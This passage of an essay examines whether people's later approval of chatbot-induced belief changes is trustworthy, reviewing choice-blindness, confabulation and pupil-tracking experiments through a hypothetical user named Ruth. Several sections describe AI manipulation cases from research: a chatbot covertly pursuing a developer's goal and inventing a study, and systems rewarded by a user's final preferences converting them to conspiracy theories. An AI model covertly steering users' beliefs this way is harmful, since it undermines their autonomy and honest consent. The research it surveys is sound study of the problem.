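# Choice blindness and post-hoc rationalization as threats to self-reported endorsement

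## What a report of approval is meant to show

Psychology experiments have found that people often accept as their own a choice or an answer that the experimenter has secretly swapped for a different one, and that many go on to defend it. This is called choice blindness. People also confabulate, sincerely giving a false account of their reasons or their past. They tend to remember the options they picked as better than they were, and they seem to like an option more once they have taken it, though psychologists disagree about how much of that last effect is real.

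An endorsement report is a person's statement, made after a change in their belief or preference, that they approve of the change. Conversations with chatbots change people's views, and researchers who study AI systems can use endorsement reports to help judge which of those changes are acceptable.

Suppose Ruth talks with a chatbot about whether her city should allow apartment blocks on streets where only single houses are now permitted. She rates her agreement with the policy at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 before the conversation, and at 65 afterwards. When a researcher asks her about it a week later, she says she is glad the chatbot changed her mind.

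The details are realistic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured participants' beliefs on the same kind of scale and counted a move across 50, towards the side the AI system was promoting, as a "flip". Ruth's answer would count as a flip if the chatbot was arguing for the policy. The week's delay is also realistic, since in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgment after a short chatbot discussion lasted at least two weeks and, if anything, grew.

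### Why evaluators ask the person

The two scores show that Ruth's stated view moved 35 points, from 30 to 65, but not whether she learned something or the chatbot manipulated her. Her score could have risen that much if the chatbot took her through accurate figures on rents and gave a fair answer to her worry about parking. It could also have risen that much if a property developer had told the chatbot to win support, and it made up a study and left out the tenants who would lose their homes.

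Ruth can't see much of the difference. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user, and the developer's instruction is such an objective. An evaluator could read the transcript instead, but a transcript is a limited guide to what went on in the person's head. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), language models' predictions of belief change from the conversation correlated with the real changes at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and consistently underestimated how far people had moved. A big shift is hardly a sign of good arguments either, because in the same work harmful hidden incentives moved people further than prosocial ones.

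So evaluators have reason to ask Ruth. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) gives two grounds for treating people's own judgments as authoritative. Doing so respects them, and it promotes their welfare, insofar as they are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off. Both grounds seem to apply to Ruth. She knows what she cares about, presumably remembers which argument persuaded her, and has had a week to live with the new view.

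An evaluator who would rather not rely on Ruth needs some other standard. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* offers DeliberationBench, a benchmark that compares an AI system's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, randomly sampled citizens who disagree about a policy hold a structured discussion, and organisers measure their views before and after. The evaluator would then consider whether a poll like this would have moved Ruth in a similar way, regardless of whether she is glad of the change. But the evaluator would have to argue that deliberative polls move people in the right way. Asking Ruth seems to leave that judgment to her.

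### Before or after?

Policy researchers ran into the same problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without taking any option away. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) acknowledges in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this leaves open whether the judgment that counts comes before the nudge or after it. One of his examples is Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving. Vivid warnings lead him to stop, and he now can't imagine why anyone would do it. He approves of the warnings afterward, although he had no wish for them before.

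The same question arises in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want. Alignment methods usually represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that this function is fixed. In their model, a person has a "cognitive state", θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI system's actions can change the person's state.

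Their running example is Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is truly satisfied. "Final Alice", as she is afterwards, endorses what the assistant did, though "initial Alice", as she was when she asked for help, might have been horrified by it. Ruth, reporting a week later, is in the same position as final Alice.

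Judging by the final self corresponds to what Carroll and colleagues call the final-reward objective. Over an interaction of H steps, the AI system tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step t, $a_t$ is the system's action, and $\theta_H$ is the state in which the person ends up. The final self scores everything, including the steps that produced it. There is a decent intuition behind this: people refine their judgments over time, so the latest one should be the best informed. The intuition works badly if the AI system can choose who does the judging. In another of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the act of showing them to him at −100. Once they have converted him, he scores the same act at +100. If the Bob who goes in does the scoring, a single act of conversion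 loses 100 points. If the Bob who comes out does it, the act gains 100. An AI system that maximises final reward will therefore convert Bob even when it has only one step to work with.

Asking the earlier self instead also causes problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts therapy with a chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves Charlie's initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Similarly, Ruth at 30 might object to any conversation that would leave her at 65, including the honest one about rents. Carroll and colleagues consider eight candidate objectives and find none that avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution. Their most careful proposal requires every version of the person to find the AI system at least as good as having no system, and in some of their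 examples only a system that does nothing meets this requirement.

A more recent proposal makes weaker use of the person's later verdict. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their values. In its example, which is close to Ruth's case, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They have the facts right and see the forest's ecological significance, but a conversation with an AI assistant pressures them, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection (or the reverse).

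An outside observer can't see a user's authentic values in a chat log, so Sharma and colleagues look for later regret or resentment, such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said". They treat regret as a sign that something went wrong, but they don't take its absence to mean that all is well, since people may never notice the distortion, or may notice and never come back to complain. In 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from December 2025, their classifiers found markers of actual distortion in beliefs in 0.048% of cases and in actions in 0.018%. They found none for value judgments. This may be because such changes are very rare, or because a person whose values have really shifted sees nothing to regret. Ruth, who says she is glad, would leave no marker either way.

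### Three things the report can mean

"I'm glad it changed my mind" is a casual sentence, and Ruth could be using it to say any of three things.

She may mean only that she now thinks the policy is a good idea, and so thinks it's good that she supports it. This adds little to the 65 she has already given.

Ruth may mean "I am glad I changed". The philosopher Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, points out that being glad in this sense means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than feeling happy. Ruth would be comparing her life with the new view to a life in which she had kept the old one.

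Or Ruth may mean "I approve of how I was changed", a judgement of the conversation that can differ from her judgement of the result. She might be glad to support the policy but resent the chatbot after learning that it made up a study. Or she might think it argued fairly but wish she had never had the conversation, because she has since fallen out with her neighbours over the policy.

These are hard to distinguish in formal work on AI influence. Carroll and colleagues use reward functions that score situations and actions, and these can express a preference about being influenced only indirectly. They name this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one reward function to another, which would be closer to what Ruth does when she says she is glad she changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls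 such attitudes "preference-change preferences" and distinguishes permissible preference change from manipulation.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) goes further and treats knowledge of such attitudes as necessary for any solution. Users want some changes in their preferences, whether or not the recommender caused them, so a designer who knows only that a preference changed can't tell whether the user's autonomy has suffered. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences, and a company can ask about them in advance. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of Meta asking users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month. It also notes that platforms have conflicts of interest with some of these wishes, and that respecting others may be unethical. Still,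 unlike her endorsement report, an answer Ruth gave before the conversation couldn't be a product of it.

### What the person has to get right

To report that she holds the view now, Ruth only has to consult her present opinion. Gladness about the change, and approval of how it came about, depend on more than that. There are four things to get right, and each of the psychological findings threatens one of them in particular:

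1. A change occurred. Choice blindness threatens this, because someone who accepts an answer they never gave may also accept a change that never happened.
2. What she thought before. Choice-supportive memory threatens this, because Ruth may remember the view she gave up as worse than it was.
3. What caused the change. Confabulation threatens this, because Ruth may sincerely credit an argument that did nothing.
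4. A judgment of the new view that is not merely a product of now holding it. Dissonance reduction threatens this: conflicting thoughts are uncomfortable, and Ruth may ease the discomfort by deciding that the change was for the best.

The pairing is approximate. For instance, a false memory of the old view will also undermine a person's judgment of whether the new view is an improvement.

An evaluator can check some of this without Ruth's help. Her scores of 30 and 65 are on file, so the evaluator can see where she started and how far she moved. But if Ruth remembers starting at 10, she is still glad about a move from 10 to 65, and nobody has asked her about the move she actually made. The cause is harder to check. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* compares people who talked to an AI system with a baseline group who didn't. This can show that the system raised the odds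 of a flip across the group, but not that the chatbot, rather than a newspaper article or a neighbour, flipped Ruth. To approve of *how* she changed, Ruth would also need to know which parts of the conversation changed her mind.

The fourth item is the least familiar. Sunstein describes Mary, whose default health plan is the cheap Bronze one. She prefers it, but she would prefer the expensive Gold plan if that were the default. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He would follow his doctor's advice whether the doctor recommended it, stressing what he could lose without it, or advised against it, stressing what he could lose by having it. Mary and Thomas will agree that they are better off whichever way someone steers them, so their agreement is no guide to which way to steer them. Ruth's gladness would be equally uninformative about the merits of 65 if she would have been just as glad to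 end up at 10. Sunstein thinks later approval is still useful in such cases because it can rule options out. For example, a redesigned cafeteria that leads people to salads they dislike has failed by their own standards.

Harman shows that the problem also affects people who haven't been fooled. In some of her cases, people are misled. A drug could warp someone's perceptions so that they make terrible choices and are glad they took the drug. An expedition could turn up misleading evidence that convinces the explorer it was worth the expense. The case of the chatbot that made up a study is similar to the expedition case. But Harman also imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't currently mind her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more deferential, and would make her value being that way. She would be glad she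 joined without having made any factual mistake, but she argues that this future gladness is not a good reason to join.

Requiring Ruth to judge the change from a neutral position would be too strict. Everyone who learns something uses what they learned to evaluate it afterwards, and nobody thinks that discredits education. Because of the word "merely", Ruth may use her new view in judging the change, as long as she would have judged it differently if the chatbot had moved her to a worse view, or had made things up to move her to the same one.

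## Choice blindness: accepting and defending a choice one did not make

Before Ruth can judge a change in her view, she has to know what her view was and what it is now, and people can get even this wrong. Most of the evidence on choice blindness comes from Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden, who coined the term after using a card trick to swap people's choices for ones they had not made. The term applies to anyone who accepts the swap without reporting it, whether or not they noticed.

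### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues told 120 people that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. On each of 15 trials, an experimenter held up a pair of photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed at the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

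On three of the 15 trials, always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth, the participant got the face they had rejected. The experimenter had hidden a card with the opposite face behind each photograph, and slid that card over while covering the original with a sleeve. The switch took about two seconds. A trial that presents a rejected option as the participant's choice is called a manipulated trial.

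Johansson and colleagues varied how long people had to decide (two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked) and how alike the swapped faces were. They used two sets of face pairs, which independent raters scored at an average of 5.7 and 3.4 for similarity, on a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar).

Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 118 people and 354 manipulated trials. Participants detected 46 of the swaps (13%) as they happened, which is called concurrent detection. Any sign that a participant thought something had gone wrong counted. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants detected no more than 27% of the swaps.

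Afterwards an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions, beginning with what the participant thought of the experiment and ending with a full explanation of the trick. Anyone who claimed to have noticed a swap looked through their chosen pictures and picked out the suspicious ones. A correct pick counted as retrospective detection, and the most generous tally included people who also picked out unswapped pictures. By that tally, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. Only one of the detections added by the interview came by the time participants were asked whether anything seemed odd, and the rest needed stronger prompting.

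Even 26% is too high for some purposes, because participants who catch one swap become suspicious and watch the remaining cards more closely. Johansson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the trials that followed each participant's first detection, and the rate fell significantly. In an earlier computer version with five swaps in 30 trials, the same correction lowered the detection rate from 32% to 20%. The corrected rate is the better guide to what unsuspecting people do, and people are usually unsuspecting when a researcher reads their own answers back to them.

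The interviewer described the experiment as a hypothetical to participants who had voiced no suspicion, and asked whether they would notice the swaps. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed. So if Ruth insists that she would know if someone had altered her answers, her confidence is very weak evidence that she would.

### Reasons for the wrong face

After taking the wrong card, these participants had to say why they had chosen it. Taking it silently could have meant only that they were paying little attention. Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with ones participants gave for choices they had really made, using raters who didn't know which were which.

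The raters found that people were no more likely to say "I don't know", laugh nervously or sound unsure when explaining a choice they never made than when explaining one they had made. The two kinds of explanation were also similar in length, tense, detail and emotion. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often on manipulated trials, and they did so in only 5% of those reports.

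The explanations were very short, though, which left little room for differences to show. They averaged 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, about the length of "she has nice eyes and a friendly smile." Johansson and colleagues reply that participants were not just giving perfunctory answers, since raters put the explanations' detail, emotion and certainty near the middle of five-point scales.

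The content of people's explanations is more telling than how they gave them. Some gave reasons that fit only the face they had been tricked into holding. A participant who had picked a blond woman might say he made his choice because of the woman's dark hair, which can't have been his reason. Others gave reasons that fit only the face they had originally picked, for instance saying they chose her because she smiled, when the photo in their hand showed a solemn woman. These people accepted the wrong photo, but their explanations still reflected something of their original choice. Johansson and colleagues put a report in either group only if all the raters agreed. Many remarks, such as that she has a nice face, could apply to anyone.

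On an ordinary trial there is no second face to compare the explanation with, so this method can't show how often people make up reasons for choices they did make. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people do this routinely, but call it a radical reading.

### Jam, morals, votes and pensions

Choosing between strangers' faces is an odd task, and people may have no settled tastes there. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) moved to a supermarket in Lund, where they posed as consultants checking the quality of the jam and tea. The 180 shoppers each tasted two jams and smelled two teas. For each pair, they said which they preferred, sampled it again and explained why they liked it better. Each jar was made of two small jars glued together at the base, with a lid at each end, so an experimenter could switch the contents by turning it upside down.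 The experimenters swapped either the jam or the tea for each shopper, but not both.

Shoppers objected at once to 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps. The detection rate rises to about a third if it also counts shoppers who later claimed to have noticed and those who only remarked that the second sample seemed stronger or sweeter. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or between mango and the aniseed smell of Pernod, shoppers caught fewer than half of the swaps by any of these counts.

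Ruth gave an opinion, which, unlike a taste, comes with reasons. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

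The statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the questionnaire. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came away, uncovering a version in which some statements were reversed. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had firmly agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to agree just as firmly that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also restated each position as a question ("so you do agree that...?").

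Participants corrected 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50.0% of the reversed issues, including those they flagged only in the debriefing. They corrected far fewer reversals with faces. Still, 69% let at least one reversed statement stand, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Hall and colleagues counted an argument as unequivocal only if three raters, who read transcripts without knowing the participant's original answer, all placed it on the opposite side. The raters also estimated each participant's score from the arguments. Their estimates correlated at 0.71 with the false scores participants had accepted and at 0.59 with the real scores on unaltered statements, so a listener could not have told from the arguments alone that a position was not the participant's own.

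In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) ran a more ambitious experiment late in Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, a close contest between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. Participants marked how they intended to vote and filled in a survey of 12 issues that divided the coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second copy that favoured the opposing coalition and stuck it over the original. Another 47 discussed their real answers.

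The false copies changed 6.8 answers on average. Participants each explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of them, usually saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp. This rate is less surprising given that, as Hall and colleagues acknowledge, the total follows from answers the participants had already let stand.

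Participants then marked their voting intention again on a 100-point line. It had moved an average of 15.9 points towards the false total, compared with 1.7 points in the group with real answers. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% were open to switching coalition, against about 10% in the polls. The 48% includes the roughly 18% who were undecided at the start. The trick moved 10% from one coalition to the other and another 19% from a coalition to undecided. That is still a large effect for one sheet of paper, though participants marked the line minutes after the trick, and it recorded their intentions rather than their votes. *Depolarizing American voters* found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback about their own answers.

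The Lund group ran most of the early experiments, so results from elsewhere matter. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) had 98 people in Ireland choose pension funds. For each of five fictional companies, participants read descriptions of ten to twelve funds, built a portfolio of three to six, and explained the portfolio fund by fund when it appeared on a screen. The experimenters had replaced one fund in the second portfolio with a similar one, and one fund in the fourth with a much riskier or much safer one.

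Participants caught 24.5% of the similar swaps and 33.8% of the dissimilar ones. The experiment ended for anyone who caught a swap, so the 24 people who caught the similar one never saw the dissimilar one. If all 24 would also have caught the dissimilar one, its detection rate would be 50%. The overall detection rate is 28.5% without this assumption and 37.2% with it, close to the rates in Lund.

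Their explanations were less like those in Lund. Of the 115 explanations of swaps that people missed, 20% contained details that fit the false fund or contradicted the original choice, while 62% described the fund they had really picked. The remaining 18% were vague, irrelevant or missing. One person, who had picked a low-risk fund of American and European bonds, said they had chosen the biotech fund on the screen because it was based on European government bonds. This person had lost track of the fund's name but kept the preference. Anyone who counted only accepted swaps would record this as a switch to biotech. So a person can accept a false choice without adopting the view it implies, and researchers need the person's explanation to tell whether that has happened.

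### What helps people notice

Time and knowledge seem to help people notice a swap. In the face experiment, people who could take as long as they liked caught more swaps than those with two or five seconds. McLaughlin and Somerville estimate that each extra minute spent on the portfolios raised the chance of detection by 4 percentage points, and each extra correct answer on a financial knowledge quiz raised it by 8. Each extra fund in the portfolio lowered it by 6. Participants who already had a pension were 25 percentage points less likely to notice, which counts against the idea that familiarity protects people. McLaughlin and Somerville suggest that these participants may have been less interested in the task.

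The evidence is less clear that a bigger difference between the options helps people notice a swap. Shoppers caught more swaps between the most dissimilar jams and teas than between the most similar ones, but people were no better at catching swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. The apparent difference in detection between similar and dissimilar pension funds depends largely on the assumption about the 24 people who left early.

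For Ruth, the most relevant factor is how strongly a person holds the view. In the park survey, Hall and colleagues found that people who had agreed or disagreed more strongly were more likely to correct a reversal, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. It is hard to tell how much of this effect came from the strength of the opinion, because people with strong opinions also had a bigger change to notice. Reversing a 9 turns it into a 1, while reversing a 6 only turns it into a 4. In the election study, however, the size of the change made no difference to whether people corrected it.

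People's general descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to whether they will notice a reversed answer. In the park study, participants who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at catching reversals than others. In the election study, Hall and colleagues found the same for people who rated themselves politically engaged or certain of their views.

Higher stakes have not helped people notice swaps in the experiments that tested this. Hall and colleagues told half of their shoppers that they could take home the jam or tea they chose. This made no difference for jam. For tea, shoppers who were promised the gift caught 19.6% of swaps, while the others caught 46.3%, the opposite of what one would expect. Hall and colleagues think the shoppers without a gift probably claimed some detections they hadn't made, though a gift might also make people too polite to complain. *Self-Relevance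 Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no protection from self-relevance either. None of these experiments involved a decision that people would have to live with for years.

Ruth's 65 is a mild opinion, 15 points from the middle of the scale, and people in the park most often let an experimenter reverse their opinions when those opinions were mild. If a researcher misread her score as 35 and asked her to explain it, there is a fair chance she would explain why she is wary of the apartment blocks.

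### Rejecting the face one wanted

In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a choice they did make, which suggests that they don't simply accept whatever they are shown.

Their 80 participants saw two faces on a screen for three seconds. Pictures of card backs then covered the faces, and participants moved the mouse cursor, quickly and in a straight line, to where their preferred face had been. A face appeared there for six seconds, presented as their choice. After it disappeared, they picked the feature that best explained their choice, such as the eyes or the mouth. Another button, labeled "I actually prefer the other face", let them easily reject the outcome. Each participant did this for 38 pairs.

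Vogel and colleagues interfered in two ways. They could show the wrong face at the place the participant had aimed for, as in the card trick. They could also take over the cursor. Once it had covered a third of the distance, the program predicted where it was going, with 99.4% accuracy, and sent it to the other face instead. Combining the two gives four conditions, including one in which the cursor goes to the wrong place and the participant finds the face they wanted there. Everyone had two trials in each of the three manipulated conditions and 32 ordinary ones. Participants rejected the face they were shown at these rates:

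| | Shown the face they wanted | Shown the other face |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor went where they aimed | 1.6% | 23% |
| Program forced the cursor off course | 59% | 73% |

The top right cell shows ordinary choice blindness, with participants accepting 77% of the swapped faces. They accepted only 27% when the program had visibly sent the cursor to the wrong face. In the bottom left cell, they saw the face they had chosen but rejected it in 59% of trials. Their average confidence in their rejections was 6.41 out of 7, and it was no lower when they rejected the face they had chosen.

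The table also shows that changing the face raised the rejection rate by 14 to 21 percentage points, while changing the path of the cursor raised it by 50 to 57. Participants relied more on the cursor's path than on the face itself when deciding whether a face was their choice. Vogel and colleagues suggest that participants may have followed a rule of thumb that a face can't be their choice if the cursor went to the wrong place, but their tests of this were inconclusive.

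The design probably made the cursor a stronger cue than the faces, because participants had seen the faces only briefly, the faces in each pair were fairly similar, and a cursor that swerves is hard to miss. The exact percentages are also uncertain because each person had only two trials in each manipulated condition, although the differences between conditions were clear. Vogel and colleagues used only faces, so we can only guess that people would reject their own opinions in the same way.

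If people judge whether a position is theirs by how the conversation that led to it felt, Ruth could be wrong in either direction. She might accept a position she never took because the conversation was smooth and pleasant, or disown one she had reached because the conversation was pushy, and tell the researcher that the chatbot had put words in her mouth. A simple tendency to agree would only inflate approval, but this way of judging could also deflate it.

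### Change blindness, indifference and changing one's mind

Choice blindness is named after change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a scene when something, such as a brief interruption, hides the moment it happens. The observer in a typical change blindness experiment has no stake in the scene, whereas a choice blindness experiment changes the result of a person's own decision, just after they have been considering what they like about it. The same mechanisms could still be at work. Perhaps people never stored the faces in enough detail, or the new face overwrote the old one in memory, or they never compared the two. Johansson and colleagues call these viable explanations and say that their experiment can't distinguish between them.

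The moral survey makes a purely visual explanation less plausible. Participants read the reversed statement aloud, heard the experimenter repeat the position, and then argued for it, so they had clearly understood it. Either they didn't compare it with what they had thought a few minutes earlier, or they had no firm opinion to compare it with.

That second possibility leads to the objection that participants didn't care which option they got. Someone who likes two jams equally loses nothing when an experimenter swaps them. Hall and colleagues reply that shoppers rated the ease of telling the samples apart at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. But a person can easily tell cinnamon-apple from grapefruit and like both, so these ratings don't show that the shoppers minded the difference. Shoppers who had rated the two jams further apart did catch more swaps, as one would expect if indifference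 were part of the explanation, though this didn't hold for tea.

The moral survey is better evidence against indifference. Hall and colleagues excluded neutral answers, and the answers whose reversal people missed were on average 2.2 points from the midpoint of a 1-to-9 scale, so these people had expressed a definite opinion. Indifference probably explains some accepted swaps, especially of faces and jam, but it could explain all of them only if many people gave strong answers to questions they were indifferent about.

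Choice blindness also differs from an ordinary change of mind. A person who changes her mind has usually met a new argument or thought further, and she can say that she used to think otherwise. The experimenters gave participants no arguments, and the participants took the false answer for the one they had originally given. Accepting it may then lead to a real change. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. But they accept the option first, and at that point they believe that nothing has changed.

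Ruth believes that her view has changed. None of these experimenters told participants that their views had changed and asked whether they were glad, so the results don't show directly that people would approve of a change that never happened. To test that with Ruth, the researcher would have to misreport both her starting and final positions. For example, the researcher could tell her that she had gone from 80 to 40 and see whether she objected or explained what had put her off the apartment blocks.

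## Failing to notice and failing to say so

If a researcher misreports Ruth's scores and she lets them stand, she may not have noticed. Or she may have noticed, assumed she had clicked on the wrong part of the scale, and decided it wasn't worth mentioning. Choice blindness experiments are open to the same doubt, because experimenters count the swaps that people report but usually don't encourage reports, to keep the trick secret. Moore and Haggard objected in 2006 that people may see the swap but feel social pressure not to say so. Psychologists use the term "covert detection" for noticing a swap without reporting it at the time.

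The interview after the card trick gave people a second chance to speak up. But someone who didn't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating during the task may not have wanted to in the interview either.

### Recording people's pupils

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi et al., 2025) used an eye tracker to look for covert detection. At the University of Tübingen, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and picked the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. After 16 of these choices, a photograph appeared alone on the screen for five seconds, and they then explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of those 16 trials, the computer displayed the photograph they had rejected.

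The eye tracker recorded participants' pupil size during the five seconds, because pupils widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the experimenters revealed that there had been swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 in a different order. A second experiment used much the same procedure with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

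| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at once | 185 of 328 (56.4%) | 110 of 184 (59.8%) |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 115 of 138 (83.3%) | 20 of 68 (29.4%) |
| Reported swaps picked out afterwards | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly picked out | 3.3% | 8.7% |

The second row leaves out a few trials on which a participant's words were ambiguous.

People failed to report roughly four in ten photograph swaps at the time, but could identify most of these later. The gap between reporting and later identification was widest for the first swap, which 10 of the 41 people reported and 31 identified afterwards. Ten people never reported a swap, but they did as well on the later test as everyone else.

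In both experiments, pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when people did not report the swap. With photographs, a simple rule based on pupil size distinguished swapped trials from ordinary ones 65.5% of the time, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing reported swaps from unreported ones.

### Why people kept quiet

Grassi and colleagues also asked people in the photograph experiment why they had said nothing. Those who had reported some swaps but not others mostly thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that something had gone wrong with the experiment. Nine of the ten who never reported one thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One of them reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for choosing the picture.

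Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen rather than for their original choice. They were not confabulating, because they knew they had chosen the other picture. Their reports also weaken the earlier experiments' argument that anyone whose reasons fit only the wrong face can't have noticed the swap.

Other people seem to have suspected a swap before they were sure of one. At the sixth swap, one participant said they had sometimes thought they had chosen the other picture but hadn't been sure, and added, "this time I'm very sure". In the photograph experiment, the odds that a participant would report a swap nearly doubled with each new swap, while the odds of picking it out afterwards rose by only 18%. This is what one would expect if people noticed many of the early swaps and became more willing to report what they noticed.

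Grassi and colleagues suggest that people speak up when they mind having their choice altered more than they mind the awkwardness of showing distrust and correcting the record. They point to earlier experiments in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps, and people answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught almost all of them. But such choices may also be easier to remember, so these results don't show that people spoke up because they cared more.

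### How much covert detection was there?

Across the two experiments combined, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. They call their evidence for covert detection conclusive and say it casts doubt on the general validity of choice blindness. Their claim about covert detection is more convincing than their claim about choice blindness in general.

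The combined figure comes mostly from the photographs. With faces, which the original card trick used, people picked out only 29.4% of the swaps they hadn't reported. That probably understates how many they had noticed, because they remembered the faces badly. They failed to pick out nearly half of even the swaps they had reported.

A rough correction is possible. Suppose people later pick out a swap they noticed silently as often as one they reported (52.7%), and a swap they missed as often as an unswapped pair (8.7%). If *c* is the share of unreported swaps that they noticed, then

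$$0.527c + 0.087(1 - c) = 0.294$$

which gives *c* ≈ 0.47. The same calculation for the photographs gives 0.96. On these assumptions, people noticed nearly all of the unreported swaps of photographs and about half of the unreported swaps of faces.

However, the assumption about missed swaps is doubtful, because participants knew about the trick when they took the test. A participant who had noticed nothing could look at a pair, remember explaining one photograph, find that she much preferred the other, and work out that the experimenters must have swapped them. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inferences may have affected the results. If so, both corrected figures are too high.

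People's answers before they learned of the trick are better evidence than their answers afterward. When the experimenters asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the wrong pictures. Most of the 30 had already reported at least one swap, but at least three of the ten people who had reported none also described the swaps, so some people noticed and said nothing at the time. With faces, 11 of 20 people mentioned the swaps before the reveal, and all 22 who answered afterward claimed to have noticed them. Some of the 22 may have said so only to avoid looking foolish.

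The pupil measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Grassi and colleagues expected pupils to behave as on an ordinary trial when someone neither reported a swap nor picked it out later. With photographs, the widening on these trials was small and could have been due to chance, but there were only 16 usable trials, from 11 people. With faces, pupils widened about as much on these trials as on those where people reported the swap. Perhaps these people noticed the swap and later forgot which faces were involved. Or pupils may respond to a mismatch the person isn't aware of, in which case widening doesn't show that the person noticed the swap.

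An earlier pupil-dilation experiment by Pärnamets, Johansson, Hall and others doesn't settle this. According to Grassi and colleagues, its participants' pupils widened even on unreported swaps, though less than on reported ones. In a doctoral thesis from the Lund group, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) says that pupil responses on unreported swaps differed very little from those on ordinary trials, and takes this as evidence against covert detection. Both descriptions could be right if the widening was real but small.

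The Tübingen figures are also hard to apply to the card trick. Half of the photographs that people in Tübingen had to explain were wrong, which gave them far more cause for suspicion than three wrong cards in 15. Because they were using a computer, they could also blame a mismatch on a slip of the finger or a program crash. Someone who points at a face and is then handed a card by the experimenter has to doubt either the experimenter or her own memory, and Grassi and colleagues think that a good magic trick may persuade her to doubt her memory. When asked whether anything had seemed odd, most people in Tübingen mentioned the swaps, but the same question drew almost no reports of them after the card trick.

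*This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes a field study in which pedestrians tried to recognise someone in a lineup, and researchers later presented a different person as their pick. At first, 68.3% said nothing about the change. When asked in a questionnaire afterwards, 39.8% still gave no sign of having noticed it.

### When the experimenter seems incompetent

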